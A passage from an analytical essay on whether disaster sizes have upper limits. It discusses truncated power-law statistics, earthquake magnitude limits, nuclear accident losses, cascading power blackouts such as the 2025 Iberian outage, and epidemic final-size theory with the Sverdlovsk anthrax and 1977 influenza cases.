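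mean = [α / (1 − α)] × [*H*^(1−α) − *L*^(1−α)] / [*L*^(−α) − *H*^(−α)]

The table compares a cutoff at 10,000 deaths with one at 100 million.

| | Cutoff at 10,000 | Cutoff at 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Median deaths | 27 | 27 |
| Accidents above 1,000 deaths, per 100 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Accidents above 10,000 deaths, per 100 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Mean deaths | 163 | 2,914 |

A typical accident is the same size in both cases, but the mean death toll is 18 times as high with the higher cutoff. In that case, fewer than one accident in a hundred kills more than 10,000 people, but those accidents cause 94% of all deaths. With this exponent, each tenfold increase in the cutoff roughly doubles the mean.

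Suppose an analyst has a record of 100 accidents, none of which killed more than 10,000 people. Under the lower cutoff, this was certain. Under the higher one, each accident had a 0.8% chance of exceeding 10,000 deaths, so the chance that none did is about 0.992^100, or 45%. The two curves have the same shape below 10,000, so nothing else in the record helps the analyst choose between them, and the evidence favours the lower cutoff by only 2.2 to 1. A record of this length can easily contain none of the accidents that determine the mean. It would take about 380 accidents to reduce the chance of that to 5%.

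### Estimating a cutoff and testing for one

*Parameter Estimation for the Truncated Pareto Distribution* (Aban, Meerschaert and Panorska, 2006) shows how to fit a truncated power law, also called a truncated Pareto distribution. The method chooses the cutoff that makes the data most likely, which is the largest value in the data. A lower cutoff would make that value impossible, and a higher one would make the data less likely by assigning some probability to sizes that nobody has observed. The estimate is therefore never too high and usually too low. Applied to accident records, the method sets the maximum possible size at that of the largest accident recorded.

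They also give a test for whether there is a cutoff at all. It starts from the assumption that there is none and asks how likely it would be for the largest of *n* values to be as small as it is:

*p* ≈ e^(−*n* × (*L* / largest value)^α)

A small *p* means that a plain power law would probably have produced a larger accident by now. This alone does not show that a truncated power law is correct, so Aban and colleagues recommend also checking whether the plot bends downward.

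One of their examples is the daily change in Amazon's share price over 1,378 days between 1998 and 2003. The plot bends (*p* ≈ 0.007). They suggest this may be because the stock exchange automatically slows trading when prices move sharply. If so, the cutoff came from an engineered cap, and it is impossible to tell from a bend in a plot alone whether a physical limit or a rule produced it.

The test is much weaker on a record of 100 accidents. In the worked example, it would reject the plain power law at the usual 5% level only if the deadliest accident had killed fewer than about 1,500 people. If the true cutoff were 10,000 deaths, the test would detect it only about 11% of the time, even if the analyst already knew the exponent.

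*Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions* (Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Gomes, 2015) distinguishes "rough" from "light" truncation. Truncation is rough when the cutoff is only a modest multiple of the size at which the tail begins, so the tail visibly bends. It is light when the cutoff is far beyond that size, so the bend is hardly visible.

The record of earthquake deaths appears to be roughly truncated. Between 1900 and 2011, 124 earthquakes killed at least 1,000 people each, and the plot of their death tolls is straight for much of its length before bending down at the end. A fit to the 21 deadliest gives an exponent of 0.43 with a cutoff and 0.90 without one. An analyst who left out the cutoff would therefore think the tail below the cutoff is thinner than it is, and extend it to death tolls that may be impossible.

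A visible bend in the plot does not prove that sizes have a maximum. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, has no maximum, but its plot still curves down gradually. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) fitted a power law and a log-normal to 72 epidemics that had each killed at least 1,000 people. The power law fitted the 43 largest acceptably, and the log-normal fitted all 72. Among the 21 epidemics above 364,000 deaths, the log-normal fitted no better than the power law. The two distributions give very different forecasts for epidemics larger than any on record, where there are no data to test them.

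### The largest possible earthquake

Seismologists have thousands of measured earthquakes and a physical reason to expect a cutoff. They measure an earthquake's size by its seismic moment, which depends on the area of fault that slips, the distance it slips and the stiffness of the rock. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale of seismic moment, and one extra unit means about 32 times the moment. Seismic moments follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.6 to 0.7. If that power law held at every size, the average earthquake would be infinitely large, so above some size the probability of larger earthquakes must fall faster than the power law predicts.

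In *Estimation of the Upper Cutoff Parameter for the Tapered Pareto Distribution* (2001), the seismologist Yan Kagan and the statistician Frederic Schoenberg found that maximum likelihood, the standard method for estimating the corner size, gives substantially biased estimates.

The earthquake that caused the Fukushima accident shows how wrong an estimate can be. Japan's official hazard map put the largest expected earthquake in the Tohoku area at about magnitude 7.7 (Kagan and Jackson 2011, *Tohoku earthquake*), but a magnitude 9.1 earthquake struck there on 11 March 2011. Kagan and Jackson (2012), in *Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts during the Tohoku Sequence*, calculated the corner magnitude from the local record before and after that earthquake. The earlier record contained 109 earthquakes of at least magnitude 5.8, the largest of them 7.68, and gave an estimate of 7.8. The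 new earthquake alone raised the estimate to 10.97, an increase in seismic moment by a factor of more than 50,000.

Their other method gave 9.3 both times. It uses the movement of the Earth's plates, which surveyors and geologists can measure. Over a long enough period, earthquakes must account for much of that movement. Small earthquakes contribute too little, so the corner size must be large enough for big ones to make up the rest.

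The physical method has its own errors, because its answer depends on the width of the fault zone, the stiffness of the rock and the share of the movement that earthquakes release. Doubling or halving any of these shifts the corner magnitude by about 0.6. Kagan's early estimates for this type of plate boundary were 8.5 to 8.7, give or take 0.3, and later work with different assumptions raised the figure to 9.6. Even so, the method could have shown that a magnitude 9 earthquake was possible in Tohoku before one happened there.

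Even a better record may not reveal a maximum size. Holschneider, Zöller and colleagues (2014), in *Can we test for the maximum possible earthquake magnitude?*, studied the most powerful statistical test for telling one maximum from another. They applied it to Japan, whose record of large earthquakes they consider probably the best in the world, with 180 of magnitude 7 or more between 684 and 2012. At confidence levels above about 93%, they could not rule out even an infinite magnitude, which they call physically absurd. In eight zones in and around Switzerland, telling the lowest proposed maximum from no maximum would take about 330 to 3,100 years of records, with a 5% chance of each kind of error.

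A taper doesn't solve the problem, because estimates of its corner size also depend on a few very large earthquakes. Zöller and Holschneider (2016), in *The earthquake history in a fault zone tells us almost nothing*, make an exception only for long, reliable records that include several earthquakes close to the maximum.

Pooling global data improves the outlook somewhat. In *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution*, Corral and Serra (2019) analysed 7,585 earthquakes recorded between 1977 and mid-2012 and found that the corner magnitude of a tapered distribution could be anywhere from 8.6 to 10.2, about a 250-fold range in seismic moment. Zöller had earlier suggested that a reliable estimate might take 200,000 years. Corral and Serra argue that this calculation was wrong because it assumed that no new earthquake would exceed the largest on record.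 They calculate that if the true maximum were 9.5, a truncated model could narrow the range to 0.4 magnitude units by 2042 and 0.2 by 2147.

Even on this more hopeful view, a usable estimate requires many thousands of earthquakes. Industry has had far fewer large accidents. Its plants and procedures also change over the decades, much faster than faults do, so old accidents may be a poor guide to the current maximum.

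### Imposing a limit that is already known

An analyst who cannot find a limit in the data can take one from another source. Cirillo and Taleb (2015) did this for 565 armed conflicts since the year 1 in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*. Their data looked like a power law with an infinite mean, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than exist. They therefore set the limit, *H*, at the world's population, then 7.2 billion.

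Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *H*.
2. Replace each death toll *Y* with *L* − *H* × ln[(*H* − *Y*) / (*H* − *L*)], which stretches the scale so that *H* moves to infinity.
3. Fit an ordinary unbounded tail to the stretched numbers.
4. Convert the fitted tail back to the original scale and calculate its mean, which they call the shadow mean.

The stretching barely changes observed tolls. With *H* at 7.7 billion, a toll of 150 million becomes about 151 million, while a toll of half the world's population becomes 5.3 billion instead of 3.85 billion. The bounded and unbounded curves are practically identical over the observed range, so no statistical test could distinguish them. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that analysts should think about what limits a phenomenon before fitting a curve to the data.

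The shadow mean for wars was at least 1.5 times the recorded average. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, made the same comparison for 72 epidemics. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the recorded average was 13.9 million deaths and the shadow mean was 20.1 million. The tail exponent was about 0.6, close to the one in the worked example.

The method suits problems where only the tail is unknown and *H* can be established separately. For a chemical plant, *H* could be the number of people within reach, which an inspector can count. But the result depends on that count, which the method does not check. Cirillo and Taleb also assume that the tail keeps its shape until it gets close to *H*. That is doubtful for a toxic cloud, which covers only a strip of the area around the plant, so the frequency of accidents might fall off long before the toll reached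 *H*.

### Tails fitted to industrial accidents

The most relevant industrial fits are for nuclear accidents, though most measure losses in dollars. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) used 99 events from 1952 to 2009 that had killed someone or cost more than $50,000. The losses followed a plain power law with an exponent of about 0.7. The industry's own safety analyses predicted a much thinner tail and underestimated the frequency of losses above a billion dollars by a factor of about 100.

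One proposed explanation is a simple model in which an accident breaks through one safety barrier after another, and the damage multiplies each time. If the accident has an even chance of getting past each barrier, and each one it passes multiplies the loss by 2.7, losses follow a power law with an exponent of 0.7. A physical limit could cut off the tail in this model, because losses would stop growing once there were no more barriers to break or nothing left to damage.

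In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette expanded the database to 174 events. For the 59 accidents after 1980 that cost at least $20 million, they found a power law with an exponent of about 0.55 and no sign of a maximum. If accidents often reached a limit, losses would cluster just below it, and they did not. Fukushima cost $166 billion, about 60% of the total for all 174 events.

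By contrast, the costs of the 44 accidents of that size before 1980 have a tail that falls off exponentially, much as a tapered distribution would. The costliest was a 1957 accident at Rocky Flats, in Colorado, at about $8 billion. Fukushima later cost 20 times as much as Rocky Flats, though an analyst in 1980 could reasonably have inferred a maximum cost from the record up to then.

When the two periods are combined, the log-log plot curves downwards, and a log-normal fits the data well while a plain power law fits badly. Wheatley and colleagues attribute this to a change in the industry around 1980, after which typical losses became smaller and extreme ones larger. Sornette and colleagues had found no significant change in the tail with their smaller database, so the size of the shift is uncertain. In either case, the curve is poor evidence of a maximum accident size.

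Wheatley and colleagues then imposed limits of their own to see how much they mattered. With the exponent at 0.55, the average loss per accident is $1.4 billion if Fukushima was the worst possible, $4.0 billion if the worst is ten times as costly and $11 billion if it is a hundred times as costly. (Their table lists these averages under a second model with a heavier tail, apparently because two rows are the wrong way round.)

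Dollars are an awkward unit for testing premise 2 because the loss depends on what stands near the reactor. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that an accident that made New York or Zurich uninhabitable could cost tens of trillions. The lack of a visible limit on cost is weak evidence about whether deaths have a limit.

Radiation released is closer to hazard inventory. Wheatley and colleagues had 33 measurements but considered only the largest 15 complete enough to fit. Four were well above the power law that fitted the rest: Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 explosion of a Soviet waste tank near Kyshtym. They call such outliers "dragon kings" and suggest that beyond some point an accident runs out of control. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also found that the largest nuclear accidents were outliers, although its tests had less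 power because the plot of the 20 largest events curves downwards.

The four releases are close together in size, but an inventory limit cannot have stopped all of them, because Chernobyl released about half of its iodine and Fukushima only a few per cent. The cluster itself is also doubtful, because it puts Three Mile Island above Fukushima, whereas Sornette and colleagues describe the release at Three Mile Island as small.

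Outside the nuclear industry, *Workplace Accidents and Self-Organized Criticality* (2018) fitted a plain power law to American workplace accidents, measuring severity by working days lost. The fit accounts for 97.7% of the variation across private industry. This does not rule out a maximum size, because a curve that bends slightly at the end can fit almost as well, and days lost doesn't measure accidents that kill hundreds of people.

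Air crashes are the best support for premise 2, because an aircraft's capacity limits the deaths on board. *Heavy-tailed distributions in fatal traffic accidents* (2009) simulated crashes by assuming that every plane is equally likely to crash and that the number of deaths is equally likely to be anything from one to the plane's capacity. The simulated record looks like a power law with an exponent of about 1.2, similar to the real record. The pooled death tolls resemble a distribution with no maximum, even though each crash has one, because the fleet mixes many small planes with a few large ones.

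This weakens the objection to premise 2. A mixture of ceilings can produce a straight line on a log-log plot, so the line does not show that ceilings are irrelevant. The same could be true of chemical plants if many are small and a few are very large. But ceilings are more likely to shape the record of air crashes than that of gas releases, because a crash often kills a large share of the people on board, while a gas release seldom kills more than a small share of the people within reach.

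### Why the case for a ceiling rests on physics

The evidence that industrial accidents have a maximum size comes from counting what a site holds and how many people live near it. Statistical evidence adds weak support at best. The distribution of earthquake deaths bends as it would if there were a cutoff, and simulated air crashes show how a maximum size can shape the tail of a distribution. Nuclear records show no clear limit on losses, but they are too short to rule one out.

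That is enough for premise 1, which does not depend on the record. Premise 2 is weaker because it makes a claim about the record. If ceilings had stopped the worst accidents from growing, the largest tolls would often be close to those ceilings, and truncation would be strong enough to see in a long record. At Bhopal the ceiling was in the hundreds of thousands of deaths, and the actual toll was far lower. With a gap that wide, truncation is light, and the bend it causes would appear only after accidents much worse than any so far.

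## Cascading blackouts

In a power grid, the size of an accident has little to do with how much energy is stored where it starts. A transmission line stores almost none, but losing one can leave fifty million people without power. Most of the equipment that shuts down in a large blackout is undamaged and was working normally until something failed elsewhere.

### How one failed line becomes a blackout

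Electricity takes every available path at once. When a line fails, its share of the power moves to the remaining lines almost instantly, and the trouble can spread in these steps:

1. A line touches a tree, and a relay (an automatic protective switch) disconnects it.
2. Its power shifts to neighbouring lines.
3. One of these overloads, or the voltage nearby leaves its permitted range.
4. More relays disconnect lines and generators to save them from damage.
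5. The grid breaks into pieces. A piece with too little generation slows down until its remaining generators disconnect as well.

Suppose four identical lines supply a city, and each can carry 300 megawatts (MW). If the city draws 890 MW and one line trips, the other three carry 297 MW each and the city keeps its power. If it draws 910 MW, they have to carry 303 MW each, so all three trip and the whole city loses power. The first line was carrying almost the same power in both cases. Under the N-1 rule, operators try to keep enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any single component.

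| Blackout | Trigger | People in the affected area |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada, 14 August 2003 | Power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees | about 50 million |
| Italy, 28 September 2003 | A line in Switzerland arced to a tree | about 56 million |
| India, 30 July 2012 | An overloaded line between two regions tripped | over 300 million |
| India, 31 July 2012 | The same line tripped again | about 620 million |

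In Ohio the alarm software had failed, so operators didn't realise how many lines they were losing. The cascade built up for about an hour, then spread to New York and Ontario within minutes. The Indian figures count everyone living in the affected states, including many who had no electricity supply before the blackout.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 was Europe's worst in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

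Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby. Lightly loaded lines produce more than they absorb, which raises the voltage.

Half an hour before the blackout, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators damped the swings by cutting exports to France and switching in 11 more lines, but the added lines worsened the overvoltage (*Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes*, 2026). When the voltage dipped during the swings, operators also disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. Staff had to reconnect them by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of reactor capacity was in use.

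Large wind and solar plants then cut their output by about 500 MW in 48 seconds. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so their absorption also fell. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) puts the drop at about 100 megavars (a unit of reactive power). The first large disconnection, near Granada, removed another 165 megavars of absorption.

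| Time | Seconds since the Granada trip | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 0 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 19 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 20 | 928 MW begins to disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | 22 | Iberian generators start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | 24 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
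| 12:33:24 | 27 | The direct-current link to France stops |

Each disconnection raised the voltage at other plants, whose relays then disconnected them too. Cascades usually spread through overloaded lines, but in this one many lines were carrying too little power.

Digital Substation puts the full blackout at 12:33:29, 32 seconds after the Granada trip. That trip removed 355 MW, about 1% of the roughly 30,000 MW Spain and Portugal had been using. The grid had passed its N-1 checks that morning, which are the standard test for whether one failure could spread.

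Several engineered caps failed to stop the cascade. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, but some generators had to stay connected only up to that voltage, and others had relays set to trip at lower voltages. The Granada transformer tripped when the transmission-side voltage was 417.9 kilovolts, which is within the normal European range.

Automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers to save the rest, worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency of the current. In this blackout the problem was high voltage, and cutting off customers raised it further. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that in the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the collapse, while heavier spinning machinery would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of the European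 grid.

The blackout affected more than 50 million people. Attempts to restart the grid from local power plants failed in several regions, which then had to wait for power from their neighbours. Operators had restored Portugal's grid by 00:22 the next morning and Spain's transmission network by about 04:00. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) says the last customers waited about 17 hours for power.

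### A large footprint and few deaths

Officials attributed eight deaths to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout, four of them caused by fires or by fumes from substitutes for mains power. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) looked for others by comparing deaths from all causes with the number expected from 2010–2024 data, allowing for temperature, holidays and COVID-19.

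Spain had an estimated 167 extra deaths on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, with a 95% range of 28 to 300. Most were women aged 85 and over. Portugal had an estimated six extra deaths, with a range that easily includes zero. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar figure of 147 from Spain's own monitoring system, but with a range of −35 to 330, which also includes zero.

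Over the whole week, excess deaths in Spain fall to 72 and could be zero. Some of the people who died may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway, but ordinary weekly variation in a country of that size could also hide 167 deaths.

The blackout therefore affected an enormous area, but its severity was fairly low. The central estimates come to about three deaths per million people in the affected area, whereas Bhopal killed at least 1% of the people exposed. Blackouts kill indirectly, for example when a medical device stops or someone runs a generator indoors. This one was also short and came in mild weather. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite a study that linked the 2003 North American blackout to a 25% rise in non-accidental deaths. A blackout lasting weeks could be far worse because water supplies and hospitals would fail too.

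### The record of blackout sizes

North American power companies have to report large blackouts to the government, so the record is better than for most industrial accidents. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) reports 427 blackouts between 1984 and 1998, an average of one every 13 days. Their sizes had a power-law tail, and leaving out the half caused by weather did not change its shape.

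*North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) extended the data to 2006, corrected the sizes of four of the largest western blackouts, and separated the data for the Eastern and Western Interconnections, the continent's two largest synchronous grids. All the generators in a synchronous grid turn in step.

| Grid | Tail exponent, power lost | Tail exponent, customers cut off |
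|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.82 ± 0.06 | 0.84 ± 0.07 |
| Western | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.92 ± 0.11 |
| All North America | 1.16 ± 0.10 | 0.82 ± 0.05 |

The eastern fit for power lost is poor, and the others are good. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) lists similar analyses elsewhere, which give values of about 0.6 to 1.1 when converted to the same scale. The power law describes only the larger events, which make up at most 17% of the record in *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009).

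If harm is proportional to blackout size, larger blackouts do more total harm than smaller ones when the exponent α is below 1, and less when it is above 1. Blackouts ten times as large do 10^(1−α) times as much total harm, which is about 50% more at 0.82 and about 30% less at 1.16. Carreras and colleagues conclude that in the West, blackouts above 1,000 MW pose more risk than medium-sized ones. Harm probably grows faster than size, which would strengthen that conclusion.

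No cutoff appears in these data, although one must exist, because a blackout can't be larger than the grid. The 2003 blackout interrupted about 62,000 MW of load, roughly a tenth of peak demand in the Eastern Interconnection. With an exponent of 0.82, a truncated power law is 15% below an untruncated one at a tenth of its cutoff, a difference too small to detect in a handful of blackouts.

Theory does not settle how blackout sizes are distributed closer to the limit. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020) reports that cascade sizes follow a power law with an exponential cutoff in some simulated networks, while in others cascades tend to be either very small or nearly total. If real grids behave like the second group, extending the power law would underestimate the chance of losing a whole interconnection.

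### Whether preventing small blackouts causes large ones

Carreras and his colleagues attribute the power law to self-organized criticality, the tendency of some systems to drift towards the point where a small disturbance can grow to any size. The standard example is a sandpile. Added grains make it steeper until a slide makes it shallower, and the slides come in all sizes. On a grid, rising demand uses up spare capacity, a blackout follows, and engineers then strengthen the lines that failed.

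Preventing small blackouts could make large ones more likely. If operators learn to run the same lines closer to their limits without trouble, the failures that would have prompted upgrades stop happening, while demand keeps growing. When something does fail, many lines are already near their limits. Carreras and colleagues claim this only for some preventive measures, because others, such as adding capacity, may reduce blackouts of every size.

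Simulation offers some support for this. In *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics of electric power system blackouts* (2020), random bursts of demand caused more blackouts but reduced their average size. Each blackout led to stronger lines, which lowered the stress on the whole grid. But these upgrades are a rule of the model, so the result is partly assumed. Adding many small blackouts would also lower the average size by itself.

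The evidence that real grids work like sandpiles is weaker. Weron and Simonsen questioned the comparison in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* (2005) because the times between blackouts did not follow the expected pattern. Carreras and colleagues replied in 2016 that the observed pattern fits random triggers whose frequency slowly changes, and that a self-organizing grid need not have any particular pattern of triggers.

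Their own update weakens another argument, though. If each blackout changes the grid, later blackouts should be correlated with earlier ones, and the 2004 analysis found moderate correlations. The update used more data and found a mild correlation in the East and inconclusive results in the West.

A power law could also have a simpler cause. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) proposes that blackout sizes have a heavy tail because city sizes do, since the number of people cut off depends mostly on the largest city in the area that loses power. The mix of small and large aircraft affects the record of air crashes in much the same way. If so, a power law is no reason to think that preventing small blackouts is dangerous.

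Even if grids do drift towards a critical state, engineers may be able to interrupt the drift. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) suggests maintenance strategies that strengthen a grid before it fails. The idea that grids drift this way is plausible as a warning against running lines closer to their limits and treating this as an improvement, but it is a poor reason to tolerate small blackouts.

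### Where a blackout stops

The outer limit of a cascading blackout is the edge of the synchronous grid. Generators that turn in step can pull one another out of step, but a failure cannot spread this way to a grid with no alternating-current connection to the first. Continental Europe's synchronous grid serves roughly 400 million people, so the largest possible blackout there would extend far beyond Iberia.

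Direct-current links let grids exchange power without synchronizing their frequencies. Equipment at each end converts the current, so a fall in frequency on one side does not automatically spread to the other. Such links helped Quebec keep its power in 2003 and southern India in 2012. They can also make a grid failure worse. Before the 2025 blackout in Spain, operators had set the direct-current link with France to carry constant power, and it kept exporting from Spain until the last seconds before the collapse.

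The Iberian blackout stopped well inside the synchronous grid. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that relays on the lines to France detected that the two sides were out of step and disconnected the lines, which kept the disturbance from going deeper into Europe. Only a small area of France briefly lost power. Unlike the gas at Bhopal, this failure affected almost everyone it could reach once the grid had split, so the location of the split determined the size of the blackout.

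Operators can also split a grid deliberately, which they call islanding, but each island needs about as much generation as demand. If it has too little, its frequency initially falls at this rate:

rate of fall = *f* × Δ*P* / (2*E*)

Here *f* is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the power shortfall, and *E* is the kinetic energy of the island's spinning machines. If a European island is short of 2,000 MW and its machines hold 30,000 megawatt-seconds, the frequency falls from 50 hertz at 1.7 hertz per second. It reaches 47.5 hertz, where generators may disconnect, in about a second and a half. Italy was importing about a quarter of its power when it separated from the European grid in 2003, and it blacked out two and a half minutes later.

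More stored energy slows the fall in grid frequency, so here a larger inventory makes an accident less likely. ENTSO-E (2023) studied which splits of the European grid would leave parts that could keep running, and whether any split could black out the whole area.

Fewer connections between grids would limit how far a failure could spread, but grids would also get less help from their neighbors. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, calls the interconnection with France crucial to the recovery and wants more interconnection. An isolated region might have more blackouts, though none could spread beyond it.

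Premise 1 still holds for tanks and warehouses, but what limits a blackout is how the grid is connected. Engineers can measure this limit from maps of the lines, each line's spare capacity and the relay settings, though their measurements can be wrong, as the N-1 checks were in Spain. They can also redesign the connections. Industrial accidents therefore already include failures that spread through a network, as failures in connected software can.

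SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo de apagones* (2026) describes a study in *Joule* that simulated billions of possible blackout triggers on the European grid. It found that the risk of blackouts could rise as the grid approaches zero carbon emissions, but that spending another €1.1 to €2.5 billion a year on stability and transmission could reduce it. This would raise Europe's spending on its power system by only about 2%.

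## Pathogens that replicate

A virus needs a route from one victim to the next, just as a blackout needs existing power lines to spread. But the virus multiplies in each victim, so the amount that escapes can be tiny compared with the amount that eventually does the harm. This undermines half of premise 1, because the size of the original stock may not limit the death toll, although the number of people exposed still does.

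### The final size of an epidemic

The basic reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune. At *R* = 2, one case leads to two, then four, then eight, and the 20th round would produce about a million new cases. If *R* is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. Britton and Pardoux (2018) prove in *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community* that a large outbreak is possible only when *R* is above 1.

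Growth slows as infected people increasingly meet others who have already had the disease. The final-size equation gives *z*, the share of the population that has caught it by the end. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* derives it roughly as follows:

1. In a population of *N* people, *zN* catch the disease.
2. Each passes it on *R* times on average, which makes *RzN* transmissions. Some of these reach people who have already had it and do nothing.
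3. Shared among *N* people, that is an average of *Rz* transmissions each.
4. If the transmissions land at random, the chance that a given person receives none is e^(−*Rz*).
5. The people who receive none are the ones who escape infection, and they make up a share of 1 − *z*.

So 1 − *z* = e^(−*Rz*), or:

*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*)

Because *z* is on both sides, the usual way to solve the equation is to start with a guess of 100% and keep feeding the answer back in. For *R* = 2 this gives 86%, then 82%, then 81%, and settles at 80%.

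| *R* | Share eventually infected | Herd immunity threshold | Chance that an outbreak from one case dies out early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 33% | 42–67% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 20–50% |
| 3 | 94% | 67% | 6–33% |

The herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/*R*, is the immune share of the population above which each case causes less than one new case on average. Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025) point out in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* that many new cases can still follow, because many people are already infected when the population reaches the threshold. At *R* = 2, another 30% of the population catches the disease after that.

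The amount first released does not appear in the equation. Strictly speaking, the people infected at the very start should be in it, and *Stochastic epidemic models* (2009) includes them as a share *ε*:

1 − *z* = (1 − *ε*) × e^(−*Rz*)

In a city of a million people with *R* = 2, starting with 1,000 infected people instead of one adds about 340 infections to a total of about 797,000. By contrast, the area a toxic gas endangers grows nearly in proportion to the tonnage.

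The equation assumes that everyone is equally susceptible and equally likely to meet everyone else, and that nobody changes their behaviour. None of this is true of a real city, so the percentages are only rough guides. The initial quantity drops out because nearly all the infections come from people who caught the disease from someone else, and this reason depends less on those assumptions.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk, 1979

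In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military microbiology site in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff had removed a clogged exhaust filter without replacing it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for the outbreak.

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, worked out what had happened from interviews with families and survivors, autopsy notes, gravestones and a list of the dead. They mapped where 66 patients had probably been in the daytime that week, and placed 60 of them in a narrow strip about 4 km long, from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 km away. The wind blew in that direction for most of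 2 April, but rarely in the rest of the month.

They identified 66 deaths and 11 survivors. The true toll may be higher, since the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. Dhawan and colleagues cite witnesses who put the toll at about 105 and an article with a figure as high as a thousand.

Anthrax bacteria multiply inside a victim but do not normally spread from person to person, and Meselson and colleagues found no evidence that they did in this accident. *R* was therefore close to zero, and the accident resembled a chemical release. The number of spores a person inhaled was proportional to the number released and depended on where the person was in the plume.

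Estimates of the release range from a few milligrams to nearly a gram and, as with chlorine, nearly all of it missed people. Under the low estimate's assumptions, the release contained about half a million doses, each with an even chance of killing an adult, or roughly 7,600 for each person who died. The high estimate implies about 13 million doses, or 200,000 per death.

A larger release would have killed more people. At a ceramics factory's pipe shop 2.8 km downwind, about 2% of the workers died. Ten times as many spores would have killed about 9% or 18% of them, depending on which of two models of the lethal dose is right. The death toll also depended on the wind, because the site was near the southern edge of Sverdlovsk and a wind from the south would have carried the plume over much more of the city.

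### The influenza of 1977

The H1N1 subtype of influenza virus stopped circulating among people in 1957, when another subtype replaced it, but reappeared in northern China in May 1977. *The return of the historic influenza A H1N1 virus* (Chakraverty, Cunningham and Pereira, 1982) describes how it reached the Soviet Union and Hong Kong by November and then spread quickly through Europe, America and South-East Asia. By April 1978 there were cases in Australia and South America.

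Most of the patients were young, because many older people had been exposed to the virus before 1957. In Britain, 2% of 11- to 15-year-olds had antibodies to it in 1977, compared with 45% of people aged 31 to 50. By 1981 the figures had risen to 67% and 79%.

In British boarding schools and similar places, between 20% and 70% of people fell ill. If everyone there was susceptible and every infection caused illness, the final-size equation gives an *R* of about 1.1 for the lowest figure and 1.7 for the highest. These estimates are crude, but they show how sharply outbreak size rises once *R* passes 1.

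Influenza viruses accumulate genetic changes at a steady rate as they spread. Wertheim (2010), in *The Re-Emergence of H1N1 Influenza Virus in 1977*, found that the 1977 virus lacked about 27 years of these changes. It closely matched strains from around 1950, which is hard to explain unless it had been kept frozen in between. Wertheim also estimated that the virus had circulated for about a year before anyone detected it, so its discovery in China does not prove that it escaped there.

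Most of the dispute is now about how the virus got out. Rozo and Gronvall, in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, think a failed vaccine or vaccine trial is more likely than a single laboratory accident, though they do not rule out an accident or a deliberate release. Many early samples had a trait typical of weakened vaccine strains, and almost identical viruses appeared in three parts of China at nearly the same time. C. M. Chu, a leading Chinese virologist, later described trials that had exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1.

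*A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic* (Burke and Schleunes, 2024) offers an explanation for the timing. In early 1976 a swine influenza virus, also H1N1, infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Fear of a pandemic led the United States to begin a national vaccination programme and other countries to start their own H1N1 research. A stored strain probably escaped from that work and caused a pandemic.

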